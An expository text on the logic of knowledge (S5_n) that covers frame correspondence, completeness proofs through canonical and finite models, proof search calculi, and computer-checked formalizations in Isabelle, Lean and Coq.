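Suppose first that a frame is transitive and Löb's formula is false at s under some valuation. Then K_i(K_i p → p) is true at s and K_i p is false, so p is false at some t_1 accessible from s. Since K_i p → p is true at t_1, K_i p is false there, so p is false at some t_2 accessible from t_1. By transitivity, t_2 is accessible from s, so K_i p → p is also true at t_2. Repeating this argument gives an infinite path s, t_1, t_2, t_3, ... in the frame.

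For the converse, we need a valuation that refutes the formula on every other frame:

- If the relation is not transitive, there are worlds with s R_i t and t R_i u but no arrow from s to u. Let p be false only at t and u. The only accessible world from s where p is false is t, and K_i p is false at t because of u. So K_i(K_i p → p) is true at s, but K_i p is false there.
- If an infinite path starts at s, let p be false at exactly the worlds where infinite paths start. Whenever p is false at a world, it is also false at the next world on the path, so K_i p is false too. K_i p → p is therefore true everywhere, which makes K_i(K_i p → p) true at s. But K_i p is false at s.

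No first-order condition can express the absence of infinite paths. *Frames* proves this with the compactness theorem, which states that a set of first-order sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets does. Suppose some first-order sentence α were true on exactly the frames where Löb's formula is valid. Let w_0, w_1, w_2 and so on be names for worlds, and add to α the sentences "w_0 R_i w_1", "w_1 R_i w_2" and so on. Any finite number of the added sentences are true together with α on a long enough finite line of worlds, where each world has arrows to all later ones. By compactness, α and all the added sentences are true together on some frame. That frame has an infinite path, so Löb's formula is not valid on it, which contradicts the choice of α.

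For Löb's axiom, a smallest set does exist, but no first-order formula describes it. In *Sahlqvist correspondence for modal mu-calculus*, van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Hodkinson (2011) note that the usual method still works if we allow conditions that are not first-order. They prove a version of Sahlqvist's theorem for a richer modal language that can express induction and recursion.

Löb's formula cannot be a law of knowledge, because T requires every world to have an arrow to itself and Löb's formula forbids such arrows. The McKinsey formula, K_i M_i p → M_i K_i p, is compatible with S5, but only for agents who know every truth. In S5, only the innermost of several nested operators matters, so the formula is equivalent to M_i p → K_i p. This is valid on a frame with an equivalence relation only if each world has an arrow to itself and no other world, so that the agent considers no other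 world possible.

In that setting the McKinsey formula does have a first-order condition, and transitivity alone is enough to give it one. *Frames* proves that, when the relation is transitive, the formula is valid exactly when every world has an arrow to a world whose only outgoing arrow leads back to itself. Yet the conjunction of the McKinsey formula with 4 is not equivalent to any Sahlqvist formula, so Sahlqvist's class does not contain every axiom with a first-order condition, even up to equivalence. Lilia Chagrova proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given modal formula has a first-order condition.

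## Proving that the axioms are complete

The proofs so far show that K, T, 4 and 5 are valid in every model whose relations are equivalence relations. They do not show whether every formula valid in these models follows from the four axioms. For example, ¬φ → K_1 K_2 ¬K_2 K_1 φ looks quite unlike any axiom. We showed that it is valid by following arrows backward, but we did not derive it from the axioms. By the completeness theorem, every formula that is valid in these models can be derived from the axioms.

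### Derivations and soundness

S5_n is the proof system for n agents. A derivation in S5_n is like a proof in system K, except that its lines may also be instances of T, 4 or 5 for any agent. A theorem is the last line of some derivation.

Soundness, the easier half of the result, states that every theorem is valid in the class of models whose relations are equivalence relations. The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation. We assume that all theorems with shorter derivations are valid and consider the last line.

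- If it is a tautology or an axiom, it is valid by the direct proofs already given.
- If it is φ, obtained by modus ponens from ψ and ψ → φ, then both of those formulas have shorter derivations. They are therefore true at every world, and so is φ.
- If it is K_i ψ, obtained by necessitation from ψ, then ψ has a shorter derivation and is true at every world. So K_i ψ is true at every world too.

It follows that S5_n cannot prove a contradiction, since p ∧ ¬p is false at every world.

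### Turning the question around

The usual proof of completeness shows that every formula without a derivation is false at some world in some S5 model. To prove completeness directly, we would need to find a derivation for every valid formula, and knowing that a formula is valid gives few clues about how to derive it.

A formula φ is consistent if ¬φ is not a theorem. To prove completeness, it is enough to show that every consistent formula is true at some world of a model whose relations are equivalence relations. If φ is not a theorem, then neither is ¬¬φ, so ¬φ is consistent. If ¬φ is true at some world of such a model, then φ is false there and is not valid.

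We therefore have to build a model out of facts about provability. Its worlds are sets of formulas. A finite set is consistent if the conjunction of its members is consistent, and an infinite set is consistent if all its finite subsets are. A consistent set is maximal if adding any other formula would make it inconsistent.

The set of all formulas true at (A,B) in the card game is a maximal consistent set. It is consistent because any finite number of its formulas are true together at (A,B), so by soundness no theorem contradicts them. It is maximal because any formula φ outside it is false at (A,B), so the set already contains ¬φ and adding φ would make it inconsistent. A maximal consistent set is like a complete description of a world, including everything the agents know about one another there.

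### Extending a consistent set

Every consistent set F is part of a maximal consistent set. Since formulas are finite strings of symbols, we can arrange them all in a list ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3 and so on. We start with F and go through the list, adding each formula if the result is still consistent and skipping it otherwise. Let G be the set containing the formulas in F and all those added.

G is consistent because any finite subset of it was already present at some stage, and every stage was consistent. It is maximal because we skipped a formula only if it was inconsistent with formulas already collected. G depends on the order of the list. For example, if we start from the empty set and p is first on the list, we add p and later skip ¬p.

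The rest of the proof uses four properties of a maximal consistent set G:

1. For every formula φ, G contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ.
2. G contains φ ∧ ψ exactly when it contains both φ and ψ.
3. If G contains φ and φ → ψ, it contains ψ.
4. G contains every theorem.

For the first property, G cannot contain both φ and ¬φ because it is consistent. Suppose it contained neither. By maximality, each would be inconsistent with G, so for some finite conjunction α of members of G, both ¬(α ∧ φ) and ¬(α ∧ ¬φ) would be theorems. Then ¬α would be a theorem by propositional logic, and G would be inconsistent.

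The other three follow from the first. For example, if G contained φ and φ → ψ but not ψ, it would contain ¬ψ, and these three formulas are inconsistent. If G lacked a theorem φ, it would contain ¬φ, which is inconsistent because ¬¬φ is a theorem.

### The canonical model

The canonical model of S5_n has these ingredients:

- its worlds are the maximal consistent sets;
- an atomic sentence p is true at G when p belongs to G;
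- G R_i H when H contains every formula φ for which K_i φ belongs to G.

So there is an arrow from G to H unless H leaves out something that agent i knows according to G.

The main step in the completeness proof is the truth lemma: a formula is true at G in this model exactly when it belongs to G. We chose the valuation to make this hold for atomic sentences. Longer formulas need a proof, because whether K_i φ is true at G depends on whether φ is true at other worlds.

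The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. The first two properties of maximal consistent sets cover the cases of negation and conjunction. For example, ¬φ is true at G exactly when φ is not true at G. By the induction hypothesis, this holds exactly when φ is not in G, which is equivalent to ¬φ being in G.

The remaining case is K_i ψ. If K_i ψ belongs to G, then ψ belongs to every H accessible from G, by the definition of R_i. By the induction hypothesis, ψ is true at each such H, so K_i ψ is true at G.

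Now suppose that K_i ψ does not belong to G. We need an accessible world where ψ is false. Such a world must contain ¬ψ, together with every χ for which K_i χ belongs to G. Let F be the set of all these formulas. It is consistent, for the following reason:

1. Suppose F is inconsistent. Then there are formulas χ_1, …, χ_m such that each K_i χ_j belongs to G and χ_1 → (χ_2 → … (χ_m → ψ)) is a theorem.
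2. So K_i(χ_1 → (χ_2 → … (χ_m → ψ))) is a theorem (necessitation).
3. So K_i χ_1 → (K_i χ_2 → … (K_i χ_m → K_i ψ)) is a theorem (axiom K, m times).
4. G contains this theorem and every K_i χ_j, so it contains K_i ψ, contrary to our assumption.

We can therefore extend F to a maximal consistent set H. H is accessible from G because it contains every such χ. H also contains ¬ψ, so it does not contain ψ, and by the induction hypothesis ψ is false at H. Therefore K_i ψ is false at G, which completes the proof.

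Lines 1 to 3 repeat the argument for logical omniscience. Without logical omniscience, an agent might not know a statement even though it is true in every accessible world, as in the neighbourhood model of the detective.

### From axioms to arrows

The proof of the truth lemma uses K and necessitation but not T, 4 or 5. It therefore also works for system K, with the maximal consistent sets of that system as worlds. This shows that system K is complete for the class of all Kripke models. For S5_n, we must also check that the relations in the canonical model are equivalence relations. T, 4 and 5 each give one property of these relations, because every maximal consistent set contains all instances of these axioms.

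*T makes R_i reflexive.* By T, G contains φ whenever it contains K_i φ, so G R_i G.

*Axiom 4 makes R_i transitive.* Suppose that G R_i H and H R_i J. If K_i φ belongs to G, then K_i K_i φ belongs to G by axiom 4. So K_i φ belongs to H, and φ belongs to J. This holds for every such φ, so G R_i J.

*Axiom 5 makes R_i Euclidean.* Suppose that G R_i H and G R_i J, and that K_i φ belongs to H. If K_i φ did not belong to G, then ¬K_i φ would belong to G, and by axiom 5, K_i ¬K_i φ would too. Then ¬K_i φ would belong to H along with K_i φ, which is impossible. So K_i φ belongs to G, and therefore φ belongs to J. Since this holds for every such φ, H R_i J.

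The canonical model therefore belongs to the right class. Any consistent formula belongs to some maximal consistent set G and is true at G, so S5_n is complete. The same argument shows that all the formulas in a consistent set are true together at one world, even if the set is infinite.

These three arguments work because the canonical model has every arrow that its formulas allow. The earlier two-world model lacks some of these arrows, which is why every instance of T is true in it even though neither world has a loop. If all the theorems of S5_n are true at every world of a model, we can add the missing arrows by drawing one for agent i from s to t whenever everything i knows at s is true at t. No formula changes its truth value, because the new arrows lead only to worlds where everything the agent already knew is true. By the arguments above, the new relations are equivalence relations.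 *Completeness and Complexity* leaves this conversion as an exercise.

Completeness also lets us draw conclusions about provability from facts about relations. The arguments for T and 5 show that the system with K, T and 5 is complete for relations that are both reflexive and Euclidean. Every such relation is transitive, so 4 is valid in these models and must be a theorem of the system. We could have concluded this without the six-line derivation given earlier.

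The same method proves completeness for the other systems discussed so far. T alone gives completeness for reflexive relations, and T with 4 gives it for S4. For KD45, D makes the canonical relation serial. Suppose that no world is accessible from G. Then the formulas χ for which K_i χ belongs to G must be inconsistent, since otherwise we could extend them to an accessible world. By the same steps as in the truth lemma, G then contains K_i(p ∧ ¬p), which contradicts D.

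Completeness takes more work to prove for some classes of models. *Kripke completeness revisited* gives the example of models with irreflexive relations, which are useful in the logic of time. The canonical relation may contain loops even when the intended relation has none, and logicians remove them with a construction called bulldozing.

### Why more agents need no new idea

The proof works for any number of agents. Each axiom is about one agent, we define each R_i separately, and the arguments for T, 4 and 5 each use only one agent's arrows. The class of models also places no condition on how different agents' relations fit together. So every valid law about several agents, including ¬φ → K_1 K_2 ¬K_2 K_1 φ, follows from axioms that are each about a single agent.

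The models are simpler with one agent. Arrows from a world s never leave its cell, so we can delete the worlds outside the cell without changing which formulas are true at s. In the model that remains, every world is accessible from every other. This is why Kripke's 1959 models of S5 needed only a set of worlds and no accessibility relation. We cannot do this with two agents. In the card game, one of player 1's arrows followed by one of player 2's leads from (A,B) to (B,C), which is in neither player's cell at (A,B).

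### A finite version

The canonical model is infinite, so we cannot search it for a counterexample. The truth of a formula φ depends only on its subformulas, which are the formulas that occur within it, including φ itself, so we can merge worlds that agree on all of them. If φ has m subformulas, at most 2^m worlds remain, and m is no greater than the length of φ.

More precisely, the worlds of the finite model are the maximal consistent subsets of the set that contains the subformulas of φ and their negations. For K_1 p there are three:

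- V_1 = {K_1 p, p}
- V_2 = {¬K_1 p, p}
- V_3 = {¬K_1 p, ¬p}

The fourth combination, {K_1 p, ¬p}, is inconsistent by T.

The earlier definition no longer gives a transitive relation. It would give arrows from V_1 to V_2 and from V_2 to V_3 but none from V_1 to V_3. In the full canonical model, a set that contains K_1 p also contains K_1 K_1 p, so it has no arrow to any set without K_1 p. Here K_1 K_1 p is missing because it is not a subformula of K_1 p.

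*Completeness and Complexity* therefore changes the definition for S5_n so that V R_i W holds when V and W contain exactly the same formulas of the form K_i χ. This makes R_i an equivalence relation automatically. In the example, V_2 and V_3 form one cell and V_1 forms another.

The truth lemma also needs the axioms that we used to give the relation its properties. If K_i ψ belongs to V and V R_i W, then K_i ψ belongs to W, and so does ψ by T. For the other direction, suppose that K_i ψ is a subformula of φ but does not belong to V. We need a set W that contains ¬ψ and is in the same cell as V.

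1. Take ¬ψ, together with every formula in V of the form K_i χ or ¬K_i χ. Suppose this set is inconsistent.
2. Then the K_i χ and ¬K_i χ formulas together imply ψ, and this implication is a theorem.
3. By necessitation and K, an agent who knows all those formulas knows ψ.
4. By 4 and 5, the agent knows each of them whenever it is true. So the formulas themselves imply K_i ψ.
5. But V contains all of them along with ¬K_i ψ, so V would be inconsistent.

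The set in line 1 is therefore consistent, and we can extend it to the required W.

A formula φ that is not a theorem of S5_n is thus false at some world of a model with at most 2^m worlds. This makes validity decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is valid. The algorithm lists the finitely many models up to that size whose relations are equivalence relations, ignoring atomic sentences and agents that do not occur in φ. In each model, it labels each world with the subformulas of φ that are true there, working from shortest to longest, and checks whether φ is true at every world. By soundness and completeness, this also determines whether φ is a theorem, without constructing a derivation. If φ is a theorem, we can then find a derivation by listing all derivations in order of length.

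This algorithm is too slow to be practical. A formula with 20 subformulas may require models with about a million worlds, and there are far more than a million such models. Better methods exist, but the problem is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents.

For one agent, much smaller models are enough. Suppose φ is true at s in a model where all worlds are accessible from one another. We keep s and, for each subformula K_1 ψ of φ that is false at s, one world where ψ is false, and we delete the rest. Subformulas K_1 ψ that were true remain true because there are fewer worlds to check, and those that were false remain false because we kept a world where ψ is false. So φ is still true at s, and the number of worlds is at most the length of φ.

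### Searching for proofs

Derivations from axioms are hard to find because of modus ponens. To derive ψ, we may need to derive φ and φ → ψ first, and we can't tell from ψ which φ to use. Sequent calculi are meant to make the search more systematic. In the simplest kind, a sequent is a finite set of formulas, read as the claim that at least one of them is true. We start from the formula we want to prove and apply the rules backward, breaking it into simpler parts.

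The obstacle is a rule called cut, which resembles modus ponens. It derives a sequent from two others, one with an extra formula χ and the other with ¬χ. Anyone working backward from the conclusion must guess χ. For many logics we can leave cut out without losing any theorems, but Bílková, Fussner and Kuznets (2025), in *Agent Interpolation for Knowledge*, write that no cut-free sequent calculus is known for S5, even with one agent. They suggest that symmetry is the cause. In an ordinary sequent calculus, we move from one world to an accessible world and forget the first, but a symmetric relation may require us to return to it.

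Axiom B, p → K_i M_i p, illustrates the problem. To prove it backward, we suppose that p is true and try to show K_i M_i p. We move to an arbitrary accessible world and try to show M_i p there. But we have now lost the assumption that p was true at the first world, so the search cannot continue. The earlier derivation of B joined p → M_i p to M_i p → K_i M_i p, which amounts to a cut on M_i p.

*A Cut-free sequent calculus for modal logic S5* (2017) presents a calculus without the cut rule, but the calculus lacks the subformula property, so a proof may contain formulas that are not subformulas of the one it proves. Much of the benefit of removing cut comes from this property, which limits the formulas that a proof search has to consider.

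Another solution is to track several worlds at once. A hypersequent is a collection of sequents, which for S5 represent worlds in the same cell. Hypersequents are enough for one agent. For S5_n, Bílková and colleagues arrange hypersequents in a tree and call the result a crossword sequent, because cells of different agents cross at a shared world as words in a crossword cross at a shared letter.

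We can think of their calculus as a search for a counterexample. It first rewrites the formula so that negations apply only to atomic sentences. At each world, it keeps a list of formulas that are supposed to be false there, beginning with the formula we want to prove. The main rules, read backward, are:

- If φ ∨ ψ is on the list, add both φ and ψ.
- If φ ∧ ψ is on the list, split the search into two branches, adding φ in one and ψ in the other.
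- If K_a ψ is on the list, add ψ at a new world in agent a's cell, unless some world in the cell already has it.
- If M_a ψ is on the list, add ψ at every world in agent a's cell.

A branch closes when p and ¬p are on the same list, since they cannot both be false. If every branch closes, the formula is proved. If a branch stays open and no rule can add anything to it, its worlds form a countermodel.

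For B, the search begins with ¬p and K_i M_i p on the first world's list. The second formula creates a new world with M_i p on its list. That formula adds p to the list of every world in the cell, including the first, which already has ¬p. The only branch closes, so B is proved.

For K_1 p → K_2 K_1 p, which is not valid, the search creates a second world t in agent 2's cell, where K_1 p must be false. It then creates a third world u in agent 1's cell at t and makes p false at u. No rule applies after that. The result is the three-world chain that we used earlier to refute this formula.

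The search always ends because each list contains only subformulas of the original formula, each K_a ψ adds at most one world to a cell, and the nesting depth of the operators limits the depth of the tree. So the calculus gives a second proof that S5_n is complete and decidable and that every formula that is not a theorem has a finite countermodel. *Kripke completeness revisited* also proves completeness through an exhaustive search, using a calculus that labels each formula with a world.

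Bílková and colleagues use their calculus to prove an interpolation theorem. If φ → ψ is a theorem of S5_n, then there is a formula δ such that φ → δ and δ → ψ are theorems, and δ contains only atomic sentences and agents that occur in both φ and ψ. For example, K_1 p → M_2 p is a theorem whose two sides have no agent in common, and δ can be p, since K_1 p implies p and p implies M_2 p.

They could not extend the method to distributed knowledge (what a group would know if its members pooled their information) because the search might never end. *Analytic Cut in Epistemic Logics with Distributed Knowledge* (2026) has since introduced sequent calculi for several such logics, including one based on S5.

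### Completeness without formulas

Economists usually study knowledge without a formal language. They work with events, which are sets of worlds, and an operator K that takes each event E to the event K(E) that the agent knows E. Halpern's *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic* (1999) compares their completeness proofs with the proof that uses the canonical model.

The axioms become statements about sets. For example, T becomes K(E) ⊆ E, and 4 becomes K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)). Halpern replaces distribution with K(E) ∩ K(F) = K(E ∩ F). Completeness now means that any operator satisfying the axioms comes from an accessibility relation. In this relation, t is accessible from s when t belongs to every event the agent knows at s. This definition is much like the one in the canonical model, but it works for any set of worlds, so we do not need to build worlds out of formulas.

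We still have to show that the relation gives back the original operator. Let A be the set of worlds accessible from s, which is the intersection of all events known at s. If the agent knows A at s, then she knows every event that contains A, as required. But she may know infinitely many events, and the distribution axiom covers only finite intersections, so it may not guarantee that she knows A.

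Halpern shows that this gap matters for S4. Let the worlds be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let K(E) be E if E leaves out only finitely many worlds, and the empty set otherwise. This operator satisfies the event versions of distribution, T and 4. At world 1, the agent can rule out each other world individually, so only world 1 could be accessible. She would then know the event {1}, but K({1}) is empty, so no accessibility relation produces this operator.

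Axiom 5 implies the missing rule for infinite intersections. An event E is self-evident if K(E) = E. By T and 5, the complement of a self-evident event is also self-evident, and so is any union of self-evident events. Any intersection of them, even an infinite one, is therefore self-evident too. Every event K(E) is self-evident, so an agent who knows infinitely many events also knows their intersection. The syntactic completeness theorem for S4 doesn't need this rule, because a formula can join only finitely many others with "and".

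### Other semantics and a weaker logic

S5_n is also complete for a semantics that starts from proof instead of truth. Eckhardt and Pym (2024), in *Base-extension Semantics for S5 Modal Logic*, replace worlds with bases, which are sets of rules for deriving atomic sentences from one another. An atomic sentence holds at a base if the rules derive it. An implication φ → ψ holds at a base if ψ holds at every larger base where φ does. Knowledge is still defined with a relation for each agent, so K_a φ holds at a base if φ holds at every base accessible from it for agent a.

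The earlier version worked for K, T and 4 but not for 5. It required that any base accessible from a given base also be accessible from all smaller ones. Reflexivity makes every base accessible from itself, so every base also had to be accessible from the empty base. Symmetry and transitivity then made all bases accessible from one another. The new version requires only that when a base grows or shrinks, the accessible bases can change to match, as in a bisimulation.

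Eckhardt and Pym use completeness for Kripke models to show that every formula valid in this semantics is a theorem. If a formula is not a theorem, it fails in some Kripke model. They turn each world of that model into a base that would become inconsistent if any more rules were added. Two worlds with the same atomic facts would produce the same base, so Eckhardt and Pym first make such worlds differ on atomic sentences that do not occur in the formula.

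Other work keeps the knowledge axioms but weakens the underlying logic. Intuitionistic logic does not accept p ∨ ¬p as a law, because a sentence counts as true only once it has been established. *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (Zenger, 2026) uses models in which worlds are also ordered as earlier and later stages of information. Any world accessible from a later stage must also be accessible from the earlier ones. If the accessibility relations are equivalence relations, a world and all its later stages lie in the same cell, so an agent's knowledge never changes between stages. Therefore K_a φ ∨ ¬K_a φ is valid even though φ ∨ ¬φ is not.

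Zenger's axioms for this logic include K, T, 4 and 5, together with (K_a φ → ψ) → (¬K_a φ ∨ ψ). The completeness proof again builds a finite canonical model, but its worlds are prime theories rather than maximal consistent sets, because a stage may establish neither φ nor ¬φ. A prime theory is a consistent set that contains every formula from a fixed finite stock that follows from it, and at least one side of every disjunction in it. For S5, it must also contain exactly one of K_a φ and ¬K_a φ for every K_a φ in the stock.

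Zenger suggests thinking of the agents as mathematicians and the stages as the theorems proved so far. Under the S5 conditions, the mathematicians are "hyper-skeptical" and accept only what was established at the earliest stage.

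## Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program in which users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Researchers have checked the S5 axioms or their completeness theorem in the proof assistants Isabelle, Lean and Coq (now called Rocq).

In Lean and Coq, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. *Formalization of PAL·S5 in Proof Assistant* (Li, 2020) explains this with modus ponens. A proof of φ → ψ is a function that turns any proof of φ into a proof of ψ, so applying it to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. To check a proof, Lean checks that the program has the right type. Isabelle/HOL, the most common form of Isabelle, uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over sets and functions as well as individuals.

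Users usually state intermediate results and let search procedures connect them instead of writing out every step. Lean also lets them write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. In *Finishing Oltean's Completeness Proof in Lean 4 for Hybrid Logic L(∀)*, Ericson (2026) filled the last such gaps in a proof about a related logic and had Lean list the axioms the finished proof depends on.

A proof assistant does not check whether the definitions mean what their author intended, or whether the paper describing the code is correct. Li's paper, for example, prints axiom 4 backward, as K_i K_i φ → K_i φ, which is an instance of T. The misprint is harmless because the printed list also contains T and 5, and 4 follows from them.

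### Deep and shallow embeddings

One of the two ways to put epistemic logic into a proof assistant is a deep embedding, in which formulas are a data type. K_i φ is built from an agent i and a shorter formula φ, and a separate function determines whether it is true at a given world. Derivations can be a data type too. We can then prove the truth lemma by induction on formulas and the soundness theorem by induction on derivations. *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* (Bentzen 2019) uses a deep embedding for this reason.

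In a shallow embedding, there is no data type of formulas. A proposition is a function from worlds to truth values, and K_i is an abbreviation in the proof assistant's own logic. Philipse (2021), in *Distributed Knowledge Proofs in the Coq Proof Assistant*, defines K_i p as the function that is true at a world x when

for every world y, if x R_i y, then p is true at y.

A shallow embedding defines the knowledge operator by its usual truth clause, so proving an axiom becomes ordinary reasoning about "for every" statements. Adding an operator takes only one more definition, whereas in a deep embedding we would have to extend the data type of formulas and every induction over it. But a shallow embedding cannot express completeness, because it has no formulas or derivations to quantify over.

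A shallow embedding suits proofs of frame correspondence because its propositions include every set of worlds. We can therefore choose p as in the earlier proof that T requires a reflexive relation. In a deep embedding, we would also have to quantify over valuations, because a single model may have no formula that is true at exactly the worlds we need.

### The Isabelle entry on epistemic logic

Asta Halkjær From's *Epistemic Logic: Completeness of Modal Logics* is a deep embedding in Isabelle/HOL, first published in 2018 in an online archive of formal proofs. It builds formulas from falsity and atomic sentences using "or", "and", "if … then" and K_i, with ¬φ as an abbreviation for "if φ, then falsity".

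A frame is a record with one field for a set W of worlds and another for a function that gives the set of worlds accessible to each agent from each world. A Kripke model adds a field for the valuation. The accessibility function may also return objects outside W, so K_i φ is defined to be true at w when φ is true at every world in W that is accessible to agent i from w.

The definitions of the relation properties have the same restriction and apply to all agents at once. For example, a model is reflexive if every world in W is accessible from itself for every agent. The definitions of symmetric, transitive and Euclidean models follow the same pattern.

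The part called "S5 Axioms" contains five theorems about truth at a world w. All of them except distribution assume that w is in W. The table lists their other hypotheses.

| Theorem | Conclusion at w | Other hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ → ψ)) → K_i ψ | None |
| Generalization (necessitation) | K_i φ | φ is true at every world of every model |
| Truth | K_i φ → φ | The model is reflexive |
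| Positive introspection | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | The model is transitive |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | The model is symmetric and transitive |

These hypotheses match the pen-and-paper proofs, except that the one for generalization is stronger than necessary, because the proof requires only that φ be true at every world in the model that contains w.

The entry proves negative introspection from symmetry and transitivity, as Fagin and colleagues do. Reflexivity is not among the hypotheses, so the proof cannot rely on it. The entry later proves the axiom from the Euclidean property, in the part on K5, the system that adds only axiom 5 to system K. There the axiom has the form M_i φ → K_i M_i φ, and a one-line proof has Isabelle unfold the definitions and search for the argument.

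### One proof in two versions

The table compares the pen-and-paper proof of negative introspection with the one in Isabelle, using the same letters for both.

| On paper | In Isabelle |
|---|---|
| Assume that ¬K_i φ is true at s. | Make the same assumption. |
| φ is false at some t with s R_i t. | Obtain a t in W that is accessible from s and where φ is false. |
| Let u be any world with s R_i u. Symmetry gives u R_i s, and transitivity then gives u R_i t. | For every u in W that is accessible from s, t is in W and accessible from u. |
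| So ¬K_i φ is true at u. | So ¬K_i φ is true at every such u. |
| So K_i ¬K_i φ is true at s. | So K_i ¬K_i φ is true at s. |

The main difference is in the third row. The paper version shows which arrow to reverse and which two to join. The Isabelle proof lists only the facts to use (symmetry, transitivity, the arrow from s to t, and the membership of s and t in W), and a search procedure finds the steps. A reader learns more from the paper version about why the axiom holds, but the Isabelle version states which worlds are in W, which the paper version leaves implicit.

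### Completeness for a family of systems

The entry also proves soundness and completeness for K, T, KB, K4, K5, S4 and S5, where KB is system K with axiom B and K4 is system K with axiom 4. It does so with one proof system that has a parameter A for the extra axioms. The fixed part is system K. Two general theorems cover every choice of A:

- If all the axioms in A are valid in a class of models, so is every theorem.
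- If the canonical model for A belongs to a class of models, every formula valid in that class is a theorem.

Each system still needs a proof that its canonical model has the right properties. The entry proves the property for each axiom once, for any A that contains that axiom. The proof that axiom T makes the canonical relation reflexive therefore works for the systems T, S4 and S5, and the completeness proof for S5 takes only a few lines. *Formalized Soundness and Completeness of Epistemic Logic* (2021) describes this approach, and its abstract calls such arguments compositional.

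The completeness proof for K follows the textbook by Fagin and colleagues. The extensions, most of them added in 2021, follow *Modal Logic* by Blackburn, de Rijke and Venema. The entry defines S5 in two ways, with axioms T, B and 4 or with axioms T and 5, and derives each set from the other.

The completeness theorems also cover derivations from assumptions. A formula φ is derivable from a set G if G contains formulas χ_1, …, χ_m for which χ_1 → (… → (χ_m → φ)) is a theorem. Necessitation therefore never applies to an assumption. Bentzen restricts necessitation in the same way as Hakli and Negri and proves the deduction theorem by induction.

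### Developments in Lean and Coq

Four other developments treat S5. Bentzen and Li each prove completeness, and Philipse provides a tool for proving particular statements about knowledge. *Formalizing a Many-Sorted Hybrid Polyadic Modal Logic in Lean* (Oltean, Macovei and Leustean, 2026) presents a general framework for verifying programs and security protocols, with S5 as an example.

| Development | Program | Agents | Embedding | What it proves |
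|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentzen | Lean | One | Deep | Soundness, completeness and the deduction theorem |
| Li | Lean | Several | Deep | Soundness, completeness and the elimination of announcements |
| Philipse | Coq | Several | Shallow | Rules for individual and group knowledge |
| Oltean and colleagues | Lean | One | Shallow, inside a deeply embedded logic | Soundness of the larger logic |

Bentzen's proof takes about 1,500 lines, a third of which are not needed to prove completeness. An earlier version stored assumptions in lists, which made induction easy. But lists in Lean are finite and maximal consistent sets are infinite, so Bentzen had to switch to sets.

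Li adds public announcements, which tell all agents at once that a formula φ is true. The formula [!φ]ψ means that if φ is true, then ψ is true after φ is announced. Textbooks usually model an announcement by deleting the worlds where φ is false. In Lean this would require a new type of worlds, so Li keeps the worlds where φ is false but isolates them from the rest, then proves that the relations are still equivalence relations. Li also proves that every formula with announcements is equivalent to one without them. For example, [!φ]K_i ψ is equivalent to φ → K_i [!φ]ψ, where the announcement applies to a shorter formula. Completeness then has to be proved only for formulas without announcements.

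Philipse turns the truth clause for K_i into rules of natural deduction. To prove K_i φ, we open a box that stands for an arbitrary world accessible to agent i, and prove φ inside it. If we have K_i ψ just outside the box, we may use ψ inside, but no other assumptions from outside. To prove axiom K, for instance, we bring φ and φ → ψ into the box and derive ψ there.

Philipse's Coq file assumes once, for all agents, that the relations are reflexive, transitive and symmetric. It derives the Euclidean property from these assumptions and then proves T, 4 and 5. Individual theorems do not list these properties as hypotheses, so their statements, unlike those in the Isabelle entry, do not show which properties the proofs use.

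Oltean and colleagues use a hybrid logic, a modal logic with names for individual worlds. To get S5, they add axioms T and 5 and allow only proofs whose formulas contain no such names. As an example, they derive M_i K_i φ → φ, the dual form of B, in seven steps. Their soundness theorem shows that everything provable from a set of added axioms is valid on every frame where those axioms are valid. By the correspondence results, T and 5 are both valid on exactly the frames whose relations are equivalence relations. They leave completeness for future work.

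### What the formal versions make explicit

Pen-and-paper definitions require a Kripke model to have at least one world. The Isabelle entry drops this condition, and its theorems still hold, because an empty model has no world where a formula could fail. The logic of Oltean and colleagues divides worlds into several sorts. They require each sort to have at least one world because the soundness proof for one rule has to pick a world of a given sort.

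In Isabelle, each model's worlds must belong to some type, and a hypothesis cannot range over all types at once, so a completeness theorem cannot assume that a formula is valid in every model. The entry's completeness theorems assume only that the formula is true in the relevant models whose worlds are sets of formulas, as they are in the canonical model. This is enough to show that the formula is a theorem, and by soundness it is then true in models of the same class with any type of world. Bentzen instead defines all worlds as sets of formulas and notes that this loses no generality.

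The developments also differ in how many agents they allow. The pen-and-paper proof extends a consistent set by going through a list of all formulas. Li therefore assumes that each formula can be coded as a different natural number, which rules out uncountably many agents. The abstract in the Isabelle document mentions "countably many agents", but the theorems there have no such restriction. The Isabelle proof replaces the list with a well-order, an ordering in which every non-empty set of formulas has a first member. A well-order can continue beyond any infinite list, so a stage may have no immediate predecessor. At such a stage, the proof combines all the sets built so far.

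Formalization has also exposed mistakes in published definitions. Philipse found one in a textbook by Huth and Ryan while proving a lemma about common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of φ when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. Its relation should link a world to every world reachable from it in k steps for some k ≥ 1, where each step may use any member's arrows. The textbook has "for each k" instead. In the card game, that would exclude the link from (A,B) to (B,C), because the players' arrows reach (B,C) in two steps but not in one. With reflexive relations, the mistake would reduce common knowledge to what everyone knows.

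Oltean and colleagues found that one axiom and two rules in the original 2019 presentation of their hybrid logic lacked necessary conditions. The axiom moves "for every world x" inside an operator that applies to several formulas, which is sound only if the operator's other formulas do not depend on x. They used their formalization to construct a countermodel to the original axiom in Lean.

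## Several agents and group knowledge

S5_n consists of n copies of the S5 axioms, with no axiom connecting one agent's knowledge to another's. The completeness proof showed that none is needed. An axiom linking two agents would rule out some combinations of equivalence relations. For example, K_1 φ → K_2 φ means that agent 2 knows everything agent 1 knows. It is valid on a frame exactly when all of agent 2's arrows are also arrows of agent 1. It fails at (A,B) in the card game, where player 1 knows 1A and player 2 does not.

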